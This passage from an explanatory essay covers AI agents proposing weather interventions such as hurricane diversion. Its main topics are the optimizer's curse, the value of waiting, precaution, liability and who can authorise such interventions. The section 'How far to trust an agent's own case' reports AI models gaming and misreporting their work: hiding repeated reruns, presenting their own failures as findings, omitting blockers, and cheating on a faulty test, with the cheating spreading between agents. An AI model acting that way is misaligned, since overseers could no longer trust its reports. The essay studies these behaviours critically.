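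Such numbers are only as accurate as the model's response to the perturbation. Running more forecasts reduces random error but not errors built into the model. If Aurora exaggerates the effect of heat, the average of a million runs will still be wrong. Forecasters can check the unperturbed runs against every storm that nobody modifies, but checking the perturbed runs requires real interventions.

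A safer approach would be to rely mainly on the unperturbed forecasts and compare them with what happens after a real perturbation. Hoffman and colleagues proposed this for clouds. Researchers would first show that their probability forecasts were reliable for untreated clouds, then check whether treated clouds differed from the forecast by more than chance would explain. The Israel 4 trial later used rainfall forecasts in a similar way.

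For hurricanes, the number of perturbed storms needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ kilometers in a known direction is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

FuXi's average error of 272 kilometers corresponds to a standard deviation of about 217 kilometers along any one direction, if errors are equally likely in all directions. Seven-day forecasts are less accurate than that. Even with errors this small, detecting a shift of 361 kilometers would take about three storms, and detecting a shift of 9 kilometers would take about 4,500. The Atlantic has around seven hurricanes a year, so detecting the smaller shift would take more than 600 years.

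The model used to design a perturbation should not also be used to judge whether it worked. An optimizer selects the perturbations that the model predicts will be most effective, so it tends to pick those whose effects the model overestimates. Checking the result with the same model would repeat the error. For example, GenCast would have reproduced the 95% drop in rain that Ueyama and colleagues found unrealistic. A physics-based model run by a different group would be less likely to share the error. That group should also publish its forecast for the untouched storm before the perturbation, so that nobody can choose a convenient baseline after the storm.

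### From simulations to real storms

In their essay, Huang, Liu and Lall describe three experiments with the Aurora weather model. Single perturbations moved the simulated Hurricane Sandy by about 322 kilometers, made the Texas freeze of 2021 about 10 °C less severe and cut the moisture carried by a 2022 storm system by about 5%. They propose that researchers first run more experiments on past disasters and work out which measurements a real attempt would need. Regional pilot studies would follow, while scientists developed rules with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Limited operations would come only later, under formal international oversight and with systematic monitoring of the results.

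The order is sensible, but the plan sets no standard for moving a method to the next stage. A physics-based model could test the Sandy perturbations now, at no risk to anyone. If they failed in that test, there would be little reason to run a regional pilot study.

Huang, Liu and Lall acknowledge that interventions could benefit some countries and harm others, and they name liability, consent and the fair distribution of risk as open questions. They want public deliberation to begin with the earliest research, and they want affected countries to help design new institutions. As precedents they cite international guidance on weather modification and the 1977 convention, although the convention bans only hostile uses. They also suggest that the risks may prove more manageable than those of conventional geoengineering. A single perturbation would be easier to stop than a program that masks a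 degree of warming, but a diverted hurricane can do irreversible damage within hours.

*Turning chaotic sensitivity from a bug into a feature* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, welcomed the essay but pointed out a political problem. A storm diverted from a major city might instead destroy a resort popular with rich and powerful people, who would presumably object and have the influence to be heard.

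In the Sandy experiment, some of the people affected first would be far from either path of the storm. Guatemala City lies inside the most influential of the three circles, at about the altitude where the simulated seeding made humid air 17 °C hotter. Consultation with affected countries would have to start with Guatemala, although the intervention was meant to protect people in New Jersey.

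## How an AI agent should weigh an uncertain, possibly irreversible intervention

An AI agent with a fast weather model could test thousands of ways to divert a storm and recommend the best one. A person reviewing the recommendation would see a single plan with an impressive predicted benefit, which depends partly on how the agent searched. The plan may also be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo it at acceptable cost before the harm occurred. Decision analysts and economists have studied both problems, and their results apply equally to a human reviewer and to an agent checking its own proposal.

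### The best of a thousand

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 interventions, none of which does anything. Its estimates of their benefits are unbiased, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The agent recommends the intervention with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 units, so the recommended intervention appears to have a benefit of about that size even though it does nothing. With only three candidates, the apparent benefit would average about 0.85 units.

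Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave this effect its name and suggested that it may help explain why decision makers are skeptical of the analyses they review. Their remedy is a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that the true benefits of interventions like these follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation τ, and that the estimation error has standard deviation σ. The corrected value of an estimate *x* is

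m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This shrinks the estimate toward what similar interventions usually achieve. The table shows the result for the best of 1,000 candidates when *m* is 0 and σ is 1.

| Spread of true benefits (τ) | How good the winner looks | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 9.2 |

The correction matters less when the candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) report the same pattern in simulations, in a correction to their original paper.

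Shrinking the estimates can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose τ is 2, and one plan has an estimated benefit of 10 units with an error of 3, while another has an estimated benefit of 6 units with an error of 1. The corrected values are 3.1 and 4.8. A dramatic plan that relies on a poorly tested model can therefore rank below a modest plan that people understand well.

To make the correction, a reviewer needs a value for τ, and can estimate it if the agent reports every candidate's estimate rather than only the winner's. A 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the error has a known standard deviation of 1 and the 1,000 estimates have a standard deviation of 1.12, the true benefits have a variance of about 1.25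 − 1, so τ is about 0.5.

If all the candidates on the list share an error, such as a weather model's exaggerated response to heat, the reviewer needs outside evidence to find it. That evidence could be a different kind of model or the record of earlier attempts. Anyone proposing a new cloud-seeding method should start from the shrinking gains in the Israeli trials and explain why the new method would do better.

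### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out the value of waiting before making an irreversible decision, such as building on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that people should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if they expect to learn more. According to the OECD, this extra value of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

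Suppose an intervention has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of doing permanent harm of 120. Suppose also that waiting a few years would mean a loss of 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |
| Wait for a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 − 10 | 28 |
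| Wait, learn nothing and then act | 12 − 10 | 2 |

Waiting helps if people learn enough in the meantime to avoid the harmful case. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble later and have lost 10 by delaying. A test that is right about 65% of the time would make waiting and acting now equally good.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two common meanings of option value: the gain from learning once people have decided to wait, and the net advantage of waiting over acting now. In the example, learning the truth raises the expected value of waiting from 2 to 50, a gain of 48. The net advantage of waiting is 38, because delay itself loses some value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the value of information sets an upper limit on the gain from learning. In the example, a delay that lost more than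 48 could never be worthwhile, however much people learned from it.

Delay is therefore useful only if someone can attribute effects to the intervention and so find out whether it works. Time alone doesn't make this possible. Researchers learned less from Israel's 38 years of routine cloud seeding than from the seven-year randomized trial that followed.

The ability to stop an intervention is more useful when people can tell whether it is causing harm. If they could notice the harm early and limit it to 20, acting now would be worth 60 − 8 = 52, slightly more than waiting to learn the truth. But if they can't distinguish the harm from natural variability, they won't know when to stop, and an intervention that is reversible in principle may still do its full damage.

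### When only acting teaches

Some questions remain open however long people wait, such as how monsoon rains would respond to years of particles in the stratosphere. This makes it tempting to argue that people must act to learn the answers.

A small trial is the natural compromise. If a trial at a tenth of full strength had a tenth of the benefit or harm, and showed in the same few years whether the intervention helps or harms, it would be worth about 51 in the example, slightly more than waiting without a trial. But an effect a tenth the size takes about 100 times as many observations to detect. If the effect of the full intervention would be detectable in three years, the trial might need 300 years.

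Researchers can sometimes detect an intervention's effect before natural variability hides it by measuring an early step instead of the final result. In Idaho, they used radar to trace lines of ice crystals formed by cloud seeding. For a plan to steer a hurricane, they might look for the first ripple in the jet stream. They can also gather evidence without intervening, by studying volcanic eruptions and unseeded hurricanes.

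If people can learn about an intervention only by carrying it out in full, what they learn can help only with later decisions. That knowledge may be useful for hurricanes, because there will be more of them. It is much less useful for a planetary program that nobody can quickly end, because people may already be committed to the program by the time they learn it.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Carbon dioxide accumulates during the delay, and a hurricane 12 hours from a city leaves no time for research. A government can still refuse to modify that storm and study others before deciding about the next one.

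### How far to trust an agent's own case

An agent that proposes an intervention will often also write the analysis supporting it. Recent tests give some idea of how much a reviewer can rely on that analysis.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train language models. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

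This is the optimizer's curse, except that the number of attempts is hidden. Transcripts of the models' work helped Epoch's researchers find the problem, so a reviewer of a weather proposal should also have the full record of the search that produced it. Researchers can easily check whether a training result was luck by repeating the run, which they can't do with a hurricane.

Newer models are better but not yet reliable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch graded six of them by hand in November on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference is a poor judge of whether its plan to divert a storm is better than an engineer's plan to install shutters.

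*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent could likewise mistake a fault in its own weather simulation for a response of the atmosphere.

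Omissions are harder for a reviewer to spot than errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

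If an agent doesn't mention an obstacle it met, reviewers may not notice a missing measurement, such as the measurement of supercooled water that Project Stormfury failed to get in Hurricane Debbie. Reviewers should therefore start from a list of the measurements the agent planned and, for each one, ask for the data or the reason it is missing.

#### When agents check one another

Several agents could check one another's work, but they can also pick up bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it.

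| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbor | 44% |
| In such a network, without a cheating neighbor | 2% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

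A flawed weather model is like the faulty test, because a search can exploit the flaw, as the GenCast search did, without finding a real way to reduce rain. If one agent records such a result as a success, others may build on it.

Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they copy one another. Suppose each of five checkers misses a serious error 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if they work independently, but once in five if they all copy the first one's verdict.

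Vaid's results suggest that reviewers should start without the team's record to keep them more independent, and that anyone who finds an error should tell the other agents explicitly instead of only marking the work as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

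### Precaution and the harm of doing nothing

If waiting were impossible in the earlier example, an agent that maximized expected value would act, because the expected value of acting is 12, which is above zero. But the expected value would be negative if the chance of success were below about 55% instead of 60%, and the optimizer's curse is a reason to suspect that 60% is too high. A 5% chance of a harm of 228 that the agent had not listed would also cancel the gain. The hypotheses in the 1972 hurricane analysis similarly left out natural eyewall replacement.

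Supporters of precaution argue that anyone who wants to act should have to show that the action is safe. Their position is strongest when the probabilities are little more than guesses and the harm would be permanent. An agent can calculate an expected value to three decimal places from such guesses, and a reviewer may trust the result because it looks precise when they should be asking where the guesses came from.

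The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle rule out inaction too, since inaction also carries risks. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, treats precaution as a reason to act. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Both supporters and opponents of solar geoengineering can appeal to this provision.

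In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle. Under it, people should avoid the worst outcome when they have little reliable information about probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what they can already secure, and have alternatives that could turn out unacceptably. The worst outcomes must also be realistic. Cloud seeding for a little extra snow rarely threatens anything that severe. Solar geoengineering might, but so might severe warming without it, and in that case the rule doesn't clearly favor restraint.

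The example counts inaction as zero only to give a point of comparison, not because inaction is harmless. If the intervention would have prevented a famine, zero means that the famine happens, and its victims matter as much as those of a failed intervention. Even so, a government may incur a responsibility cost only when it acts. An AI agent has no office or reputation to lose, so someone has to decide whether that cost belongs in its calculation.

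An agent should calculate the expected results of both acting and not acting, then report how far the probabilities would have to change to reverse its advice. It should also consider which choice is more likely to cause harms that its calculation leaves out. For a hurricane, past storms give a fair idea of what happens without intervention, but there is no record of a storm that people successfully diverted. That is a good reason to require a larger expected benefit before acting. The reason is weaker for the climate, because continued warming would also take the planet outside the conditions people have measured.

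### Weak seeding and stronger interventions

Most of this history concerns effects too weak to distinguish from ordinary weather. A critic could object that we can learn little from it about an intervention strong enough to move a hurricane hundreds of kilometers, because anyone could see whether that worked.

This is partly right, because a shift as large as the one in the Aurora experiment might show up within a few storms. Smith and Winkler also found that the optimizer's curse is milder when the options differ greatly.

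But an obvious main effect can come with side effects that are hard to detect. Suppose a program clearly cools the planet but also reduces rainfall in one farming region by 5%, where the seasonal total varies by 30%. By the formula used earlier, a simple comparison would need about 560 years of data with the program and another 560 without it to detect the reduction. The people who lost the rain would have no better chance of proving it than the ranchers of the San Luis Valley had.

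Scientists can also misread a large change after an intervention, as they did with Hurricane Debbie, when they don't know how often similar storms weaken naturally. A stronger intervention won't give them that knowledge, and it makes a mistaken decision more harmful. They would also start with less experience of it than they now have of cloud seeding, after eighty years of flights.

### What a proposal should contain

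Whoever proposes an intervention should record a prediction before anyone acts and give a copy to someone outside the project. "The storm will weaken" is too vague. The prediction should give the quantity, place and time, the range of likely values, and the result that would count as failure. It should also cover effects on people outside the target area who might be harmed. If an agent chose the plan from many candidates, the proposal should include the estimates for all of them and the corrected estimate for the chosen plan.

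The proposal also needs a control. For repeated interventions, the cases to treat should be chosen at random from those that are suitable. For a single storm, the best substitute is a forecast of how it would develop untreated, made by another group and published beforehand. If no control is possible, whoever proposes the intervention should acknowledge that little will be learned from it and should not count knowledge among its benefits.

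The stopping rule should halt the work at signs of serious harm, well before they amount to proof, but require stronger evidence to stop for success, especially if people check the results repeatedly. With a 5% risk of a false positive at each check, five checks during a trial raise the overall risk to about 14%, so an agent that stops at the first good result will too often report an effect that isn't there. The rule should also specify how to stop, especially for a solar geoengineering program that would have to wind down slowly.

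Finally, people with no stake in the result should do the measuring. They need their own instruments, or at least the raw data before the agent has selected or summarized it. They should analyze the results without knowing which cases were treated, and use a different weather model from the one used to design the intervention. The rain survey after the Rapid City flood showed that simple measurements can be enough if disinterested people make them.

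## Who can authorize an intervention that an AI agent proposes

Even a proposal with an honest prediction, a control and a stopping rule can need someone's permission. As of December 2026, no government or treaty has made any body responsible for approving an intervention that would change the weather of many countries. Existing laws mostly regulate the place where someone releases particles, and few cover the places where the effects occur.

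### A US law that asks only for reports

The 1971 reporting law requires anyone who seeds clouds or tries solar geoengineering in the United States to notify NOAA, normally at least 10 days beforehand, and to report again within 45 days of finishing. But *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) points out that NOAA can't permit, restrict or forbid these projects. Someone who knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, but NOAA officials told GAO they had never imposed one.

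GAO estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error and that about a third lacked the required map. The map is supposed to show a target area and a control area on the ground, but particles released into the stratosphere for solar geoengineering could affect the whole planet, leaving no control area. Only four of the 1,084 files in NOAA's database described solar geoengineering.

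Notifying the federal government may also do little to inform people nearby. The University of Washington reportedly notified NOAA of its cloud-brightening experiment, as the law required, but in 2026 the House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Request NOAA Briefing on Marine Cloud Brightening and Geoengineering Oversight* raised concerns about how the community had been notified.

In *Federal Organization for Control of Weather Modification*, Johnson (1970) called for federal oversight of hurricane experiments and of any project with effects beyond one state. Johnson also proposed a reviewer, separate from the agencies that ran the projects, who could change or cancel projects. Some scientists thought that even a small seeding project might "trigger" effects far away. If they were right, Johnson wrote, the federal government might have to manage all weather modification. Researchers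 who use AI weather models to find sensitive places in the atmosphere are looking for such triggers.

Congress never created Johnson's separate reviewer. *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy*, by Changnon and Lambright, recounts that the National Science Foundation led federal research until Congress ended that role in 1968, after which each agency pursued its own projects. An advisory board recommended in 1978 that NOAA take the lead, but no law followed. Changnon and Lambright regretted the lack of a lead agency mainly because it slowed research. A lead agency charged with promoting weather modification would have been a poor judge of its own projects, so a separate reviewer would still have been necessary.

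### State permits and state bans

All ten states that reported weather modification as of July 2025 require approval before it starts, according to GAO. In Colorado, Rain Enhancement Technologies had a public hearing on October 14, 2026, for its plan to increase snowfall in the Upper Yampa basin. Nobody objected, and the company hoped to begin in November (Rain Enhancement Technologies, 2026). That pace is reasonable for a winter snow program but far too slow for approving an intervention in a hurricane.

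Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough adopted a permit law on October 20, 2026, after Rainmaker's August flights surprised local officials. Applicants must describe the chemicals and flares they will use and how often and how long they will fly (O'Hara, 2026, *Kenai Peninsula Borough Assembly enacts weather modification permit process*). Colorado was already holding permit hearings in the 1970s, so Craig Segall overstates the law's novelty when he writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) that no government in the world had done this. The law may be new in covering everything from local seeding to experiments of global relevance in a single short text. Segall, who co-wrote the white paper with Hester that argues for such permits, concedes that the borough may need a clearer standard for granting them. Without one, an assembly that represents just under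 60,000 people could approve an experiment that affects everyone.

Other places have passed bans, starting with Tennessee in 2024, followed by Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Tennessee's law forbids releasing substances "within the borders of this state" to affect temperature, weather or sunlight, according to SRM360 (2025), a nonprofit that reports on solar geoengineering. Florida made violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Louisiana's legislature later passed *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), which extends the state's ban to substances released by burning fuel in an aircraft engine. Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against weather modification, solar geoengineering or both, and most have failed.

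These bans are both too broad and too narrow. Tennessee's ban covers even a balloon carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide, but not particles released over the ocean that later spread above Tennessee. The three sites in the main Hurricane Sandy simulation were in or near Central America, where neither the state bans nor the federal reporting rule would apply.

Hester and Segall argue that bans also block useful research and leave a state with less oversight than permits would. A state that forbids all releases can't require a careful experimenter to monitor and publish the results. Some bills are so vague that they might cover computer modeling. Hester and Segall also call Florida's ban wasteful, because airports must file monthly reports and the state has found no violations. Florida had not received an application for weather modification in 68 years, so there was little to deter, and the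 lack of violations doesn't show that the ban works.

The best argument for a ban is that residents may reasonably refuse to let their area be a test site, whatever experts think of the risk. Segall cites polling in which Americans preferred strictly supervised atmospheric research to a ban by eight to one. A GAO summary cites several studies in which most US respondents viewed solar geoengineering research negatively, but people can dislike the research and still prefer supervision to a ban.

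### China's program and its neighbors

In China, the state runs most weather modification. Governments at every level plan the operations, and meteorological departments supervise them. In Qinghai province, a private group that wants clouds seeded must apply to the local meteorological office, obtain provincial approval and pay the cost, under a rule quoted in *Public Interest in the Management of (Emerging) Natural Resources* (2020). The national plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed for rain and snow enhancement to cover more than 5.5 million square kilometers, over half the country.

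Simon, McDonald and Brent (2023), in *Transboundary Implications of China's Weather Modification Programme*, found that China has detailed rules on equipment, training and safety but does not require anyone to assess effects abroad or consult neighboring countries. The environmental assessment for the northwestern region included a survey of residents. No respondent opposed the project, but 63% said they understood weather modification only slightly. The assessment for the southwestern region, which includes the Sky River project, is confidential. Sky River is meant to increase rain and snow on the Tibetan Plateau, the source of rivers that millions of people in other countries use.

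Manoj Singh Silot, an Indian colonel writing for a military think tank, fears that Chinese projects could disrupt the Brahmaputra River and give China a means of coercion (*Geoengineering: Its Implications for India and Neighbourhood*, 2025). France's military research institute, IRSEM (2025), also expects that changes in the water supply downstream could cause tension. But nobody has shown that the seeding has taken water from India, and the targets of China's Sky River project look implausible. It was expected to provide up to 5 billion cubic meters of water a year. The best of three seeding days measured in Idaho yielded about 340,000 cubic meters, so producing that much would take nearly 15,000 such days every year.

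China has duties to its neighbors even if no one has proved that cloud seeding works. Under customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, a state must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to other countries. If a project risks such harm, the state must assess the risk, then notify and consult the countries concerned. Simon and colleagues conclude that China's arrangements don't meet these procedural duties. Even a neighbor that is consulted can't veto the project, and a court case would take years.

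The United States and Canada have a more specific arrangement. Under a 1975 agreement, each tells the other in advance about weather modification near their border, or anywhere else if it might significantly affect the other's atmosphere. Neither country has a veto, but each can object before the work begins.

### The unilateralist's curse

When no authority has the final word, the decision falls to whoever is most willing to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that 20 actors could each carry out an intervention alone. All of them want the best for the world, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

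1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 19 actors correctly judge that an intervention would be harmful and hold back, they can't prevent the harm if another actor goes ahead. Each country or company that gains the ability to act increases the risk, even if it is as careful as the others.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that actors in this position defer to the group. They could discuss the evidence, vote, or leave the decision to an institution. An actor who can't consult the others should still ask why none of them has acted. Deferring can be a mistake, because groups are sometimes wrong and a lone dissenter may be right. That is a good reason to let dissenters publish their arguments, since other people can reject the bad ones. It is a much weaker reason to let them change the weather, because other people would have to live with the results.

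AI agents change the calculation because many actors may rely on copies of the same model. Suppose all 20 actors consult one model, and a flaw in it makes every copy endorse the same 5% of harmful plans. The table shows the chance that a harmful plan goes ahead under different voting rules.

| Actors who must agree | Independent judgments | Copies with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 5% |
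| 2 | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 11 | Less than one in a billion | 5% |

If one actor is enough to carry out an intervention, shared errors among copies of an AI agent make a harmful act less likely, because the copies are usually all correct at the same time. But a vote among copies adds no more protection than checkers who copy one another do.

Real copies would fall between these extremes, since operators give them different instructions and data. Random errors would then bring back the curse on a larger scale. If 1,000 operators each run an agent with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of endorsing a particular harmful plan, the chance that at least one agent endorses it is 63%. A developer could reduce this risk by preventing every copy of its model from carrying out such plans without outside approval, but that rule would not bind operators of other models.

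### Iron in the Pacific

In July 2012 a company working with Old Massett, a Haida village in the Haida Gwaii islands of western Canada, put roughly 100 tons of iron-rich dust into the Pacific, more than 300 kilometers offshore. The company meant the iron to feed plankton, which would feed salmon, and it also hoped to sell carbon credits. The village had voted to finance the project with a loan of about $2.5 million. The project became widely known only that October, when The Guardian reported it.

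The vote gave the project more local support than most cloud seeding has had. But Guujaaw, the president of the Council of the Haida Nation, said that the villagers were told it was a salmon project and would not have agreed if they had known of possible harm or a breach of international rules. In 2008, countries that regulate dumping at sea had agreed that nobody should fertilize the ocean except for legitimate research. Canada's environment ministry began an investigation and searched the company's offices in 2013.

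Even fully informed villagers could have consented only for themselves. They were entitled to risk their own money, but the plankton grew in the open ocean, where salmon from many rivers feed. Other communities that depended on those fish had no vote.

The results were also ambiguous. Satellites showed an unusually large plankton bloom, and supporters credited the iron when fishing crews caught record numbers of pink salmon in 2013. But salmon runs vary greatly from year to year, and the project had no untreated area of ocean for comparison. If the catch had collapsed instead, fishing crews elsewhere would have found it just as hard to show that the iron was responsible.

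### Who answers for an agent's act

Nobody can fine or jail an AI agent, so responsibility for what it does has to fall on people, companies or governments. Suppose an agent designs a plan to divert a storm, a company approves it, a contractor flies the planes that carry it out, and the storm destroys a town in another country. The developer built the model, the company chose the goal, the contractor could have refused to fly, and the government could have stopped them all.

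The company that gives the order should usually be held liable first, because it decides whether to act and can demand the full record of the agent's work. The developer should share liability if the model hid an obstacle or had a defect that the company couldn't reasonably have found. The contractor is responsible if it departs from its flight instructions or ignores obvious danger. Without a division like this, each could blame the others, and the town might have to sue all three.

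The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The word "unintended" leaves a gap in liability. If a company approved an agent's plan to divert a storm, and the storm then destroyed a town, the company intended the diversion but not the destruction. The town would also have to prove that the storm would otherwise have missed it.

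European law goes further in helping victims prove their case. A European Union directive, due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the damage if the victim shows that this is likely. But an agent with no defect might still cause damage by following a goal that did not account for the town.

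Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Rules like these would help prevent an agent from launching planes on its own. But the person in control may have no right to decide for people in the storm's new path, and shutting down the agent after the flight would not return the storm to its original path.

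In *Who Controls the Weather?*, Maddrick (2026), a legal adviser at Vanuatu's mission to the United Nations, argues for making ecocide an international crime. In 2021, a panel of lawyers defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with the knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. Under this definition, prosecutors might not have to prove that an intervention caused a particular flood, but they would have to prove that the accused knew of the risk. An executive who never opened the AI agent's forecasts might escape conviction, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

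Space law offers a model for compensation between countries. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless, and even if the satellite is private. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for weather would prevent a government from avoiding liability by blaming a company or its software. The rule would not be enough by itself, because a diverted storm looks like any other storm, whereas Canada could identify pieces of the satellite.

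### Four ways to authorize an intervention

No existing institution is fast, representative, expert and able to stop an intervention all at once.

| Authority | Speed | Whom it represents | Expertise | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit board | Weeks to months | Residents of one state or district | Good on local conditions, weaker on distant effects | Strong within its borders |
| National regulator | Days, if it has prepared | One country | Potentially the best access to forecasts and data | Strong over its own companies |
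| Treaty body | Months or years, unless members agree on rules in advance | Many countries | Can draw on experts from all of them | Depends on what its members grant |
| Consent of affected states | As slow as the slowest government | Every state identified as affected | Varies greatly | A veto beforehand, little control afterwards |

A permit board suits ordinary cloud seeding, which has mostly local effects. It should not approve a plan to steer a hurricane, because most of the people at risk live outside its jurisdiction. A national regulator would be a better judge of such a plan and could force a company to stop. But it answers to its own voters, who would gain if the storm went abroad. The three main AI bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also includes NOAA. As Transformer describes them, the bills deal with AI models and their developers,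 and do not create an authority to approve physical interventions that a model proposes.

Requiring every affected state to consent would protect people a national regulator might ignore. But it would also let any one state block a beneficial plan by mistake, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If 20 states each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting such a plan, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. Requiring 15 of the 20 to agree would nearly eliminate both mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals, provided that the states judge independently.

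But a country that fully understands the plan may still have good reason to refuse it, for example if it expects to lose its monsoon rains. Voting can correct random errors of judgment, but it does not entitle 15 countries to ruin the harvest of the other five. For an intervention in a storm, the countries around one ocean basin could agree on rules and compensation before the season. A solar geoengineering program would need a treaty body with nearly worldwide membership, special protection for countries that expect serious losses, and authority that lasts as long as the program. The body would also need the power to stop the program and the money to phase it out slowly.

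Applying the same rules to every experiment would block useful research. Computer simulations need no permit, and a release of a few kilograms to study how particles form could proceed with public notice and a local permit. The rules for an experiment should depend on the largest effect that the proposer or an independent reviewer considers plausible, not only on the amount released, because an AI agent may be looking for a small change with large effects. If a proposer tells investors that a flight could move a hurricane, a permit board should not treat the flight as a minor experiment.

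### A storm four days away

Suppose an AI agent recommends diverting a hurricane that is four days from a large city. The diversion would make the storm more likely to hit an island that belongs to another country. A direct hit would cause $20 billion in damage to the city or $4 billion to the island.

| | Without the diversion | With the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the city | 60% | 30% |
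| Chance of hitting the island | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage in the city | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Expected damage on the island | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

The agent's plan reduces total expected damage by $5.6 billion and triples the island's risk.

The government's scientists should first check whether the plan is physically possible. No one has diverted a hurricane, and even in the main Sandy simulation the storm had barely moved off its original track after five days. A group that uses a different weather model should therefore repeat the forecasts, which might take most of the first day. Suppose the group confirms the agent's figures and the planes must leave by the end of the second day.

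The existing authorities can't decide in that time. NOAA normally expects ten days' notice and has no power to approve the flight. A state permit board couldn't hold a proper hearing. If the planes released their particles over Florida, the crews might be committing a felony. The 1977 treaty doesn't apply, because the plan isn't hostile. The city government could order the flight on its own authority, but it has no right to accept the added risk for the island.

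It could ask the island's government directly and offer to pay for any damage the hurricane does there, without requiring proof that the diversion was responsible. The expected cost of that promise is 15% of $4 billion, or $0.6 billion, which is one-tenth of what the city expects to save. Without such a promise, the island would have to go to court after a strike. The formula used earlier for floods would put the probability that the diversion was responsible at 1 − 0.05/0.15, or about 67%, but only if the court accepted the agent's forecasts.

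Money can't replace the people who might die, so the city's government would also have to help the island evacuate. If the island still refuses, or can't answer by the end of the second day, the planes should stay on the ground. Even a small country's refusal should stand despite the $5.6 billion in expected losses, because the hurricane causes those losses, while the diversion would deliberately move part of the danger to people who had refused it. The city also has four days to evacuate, and the agent can help plan that without anyone else's permission.

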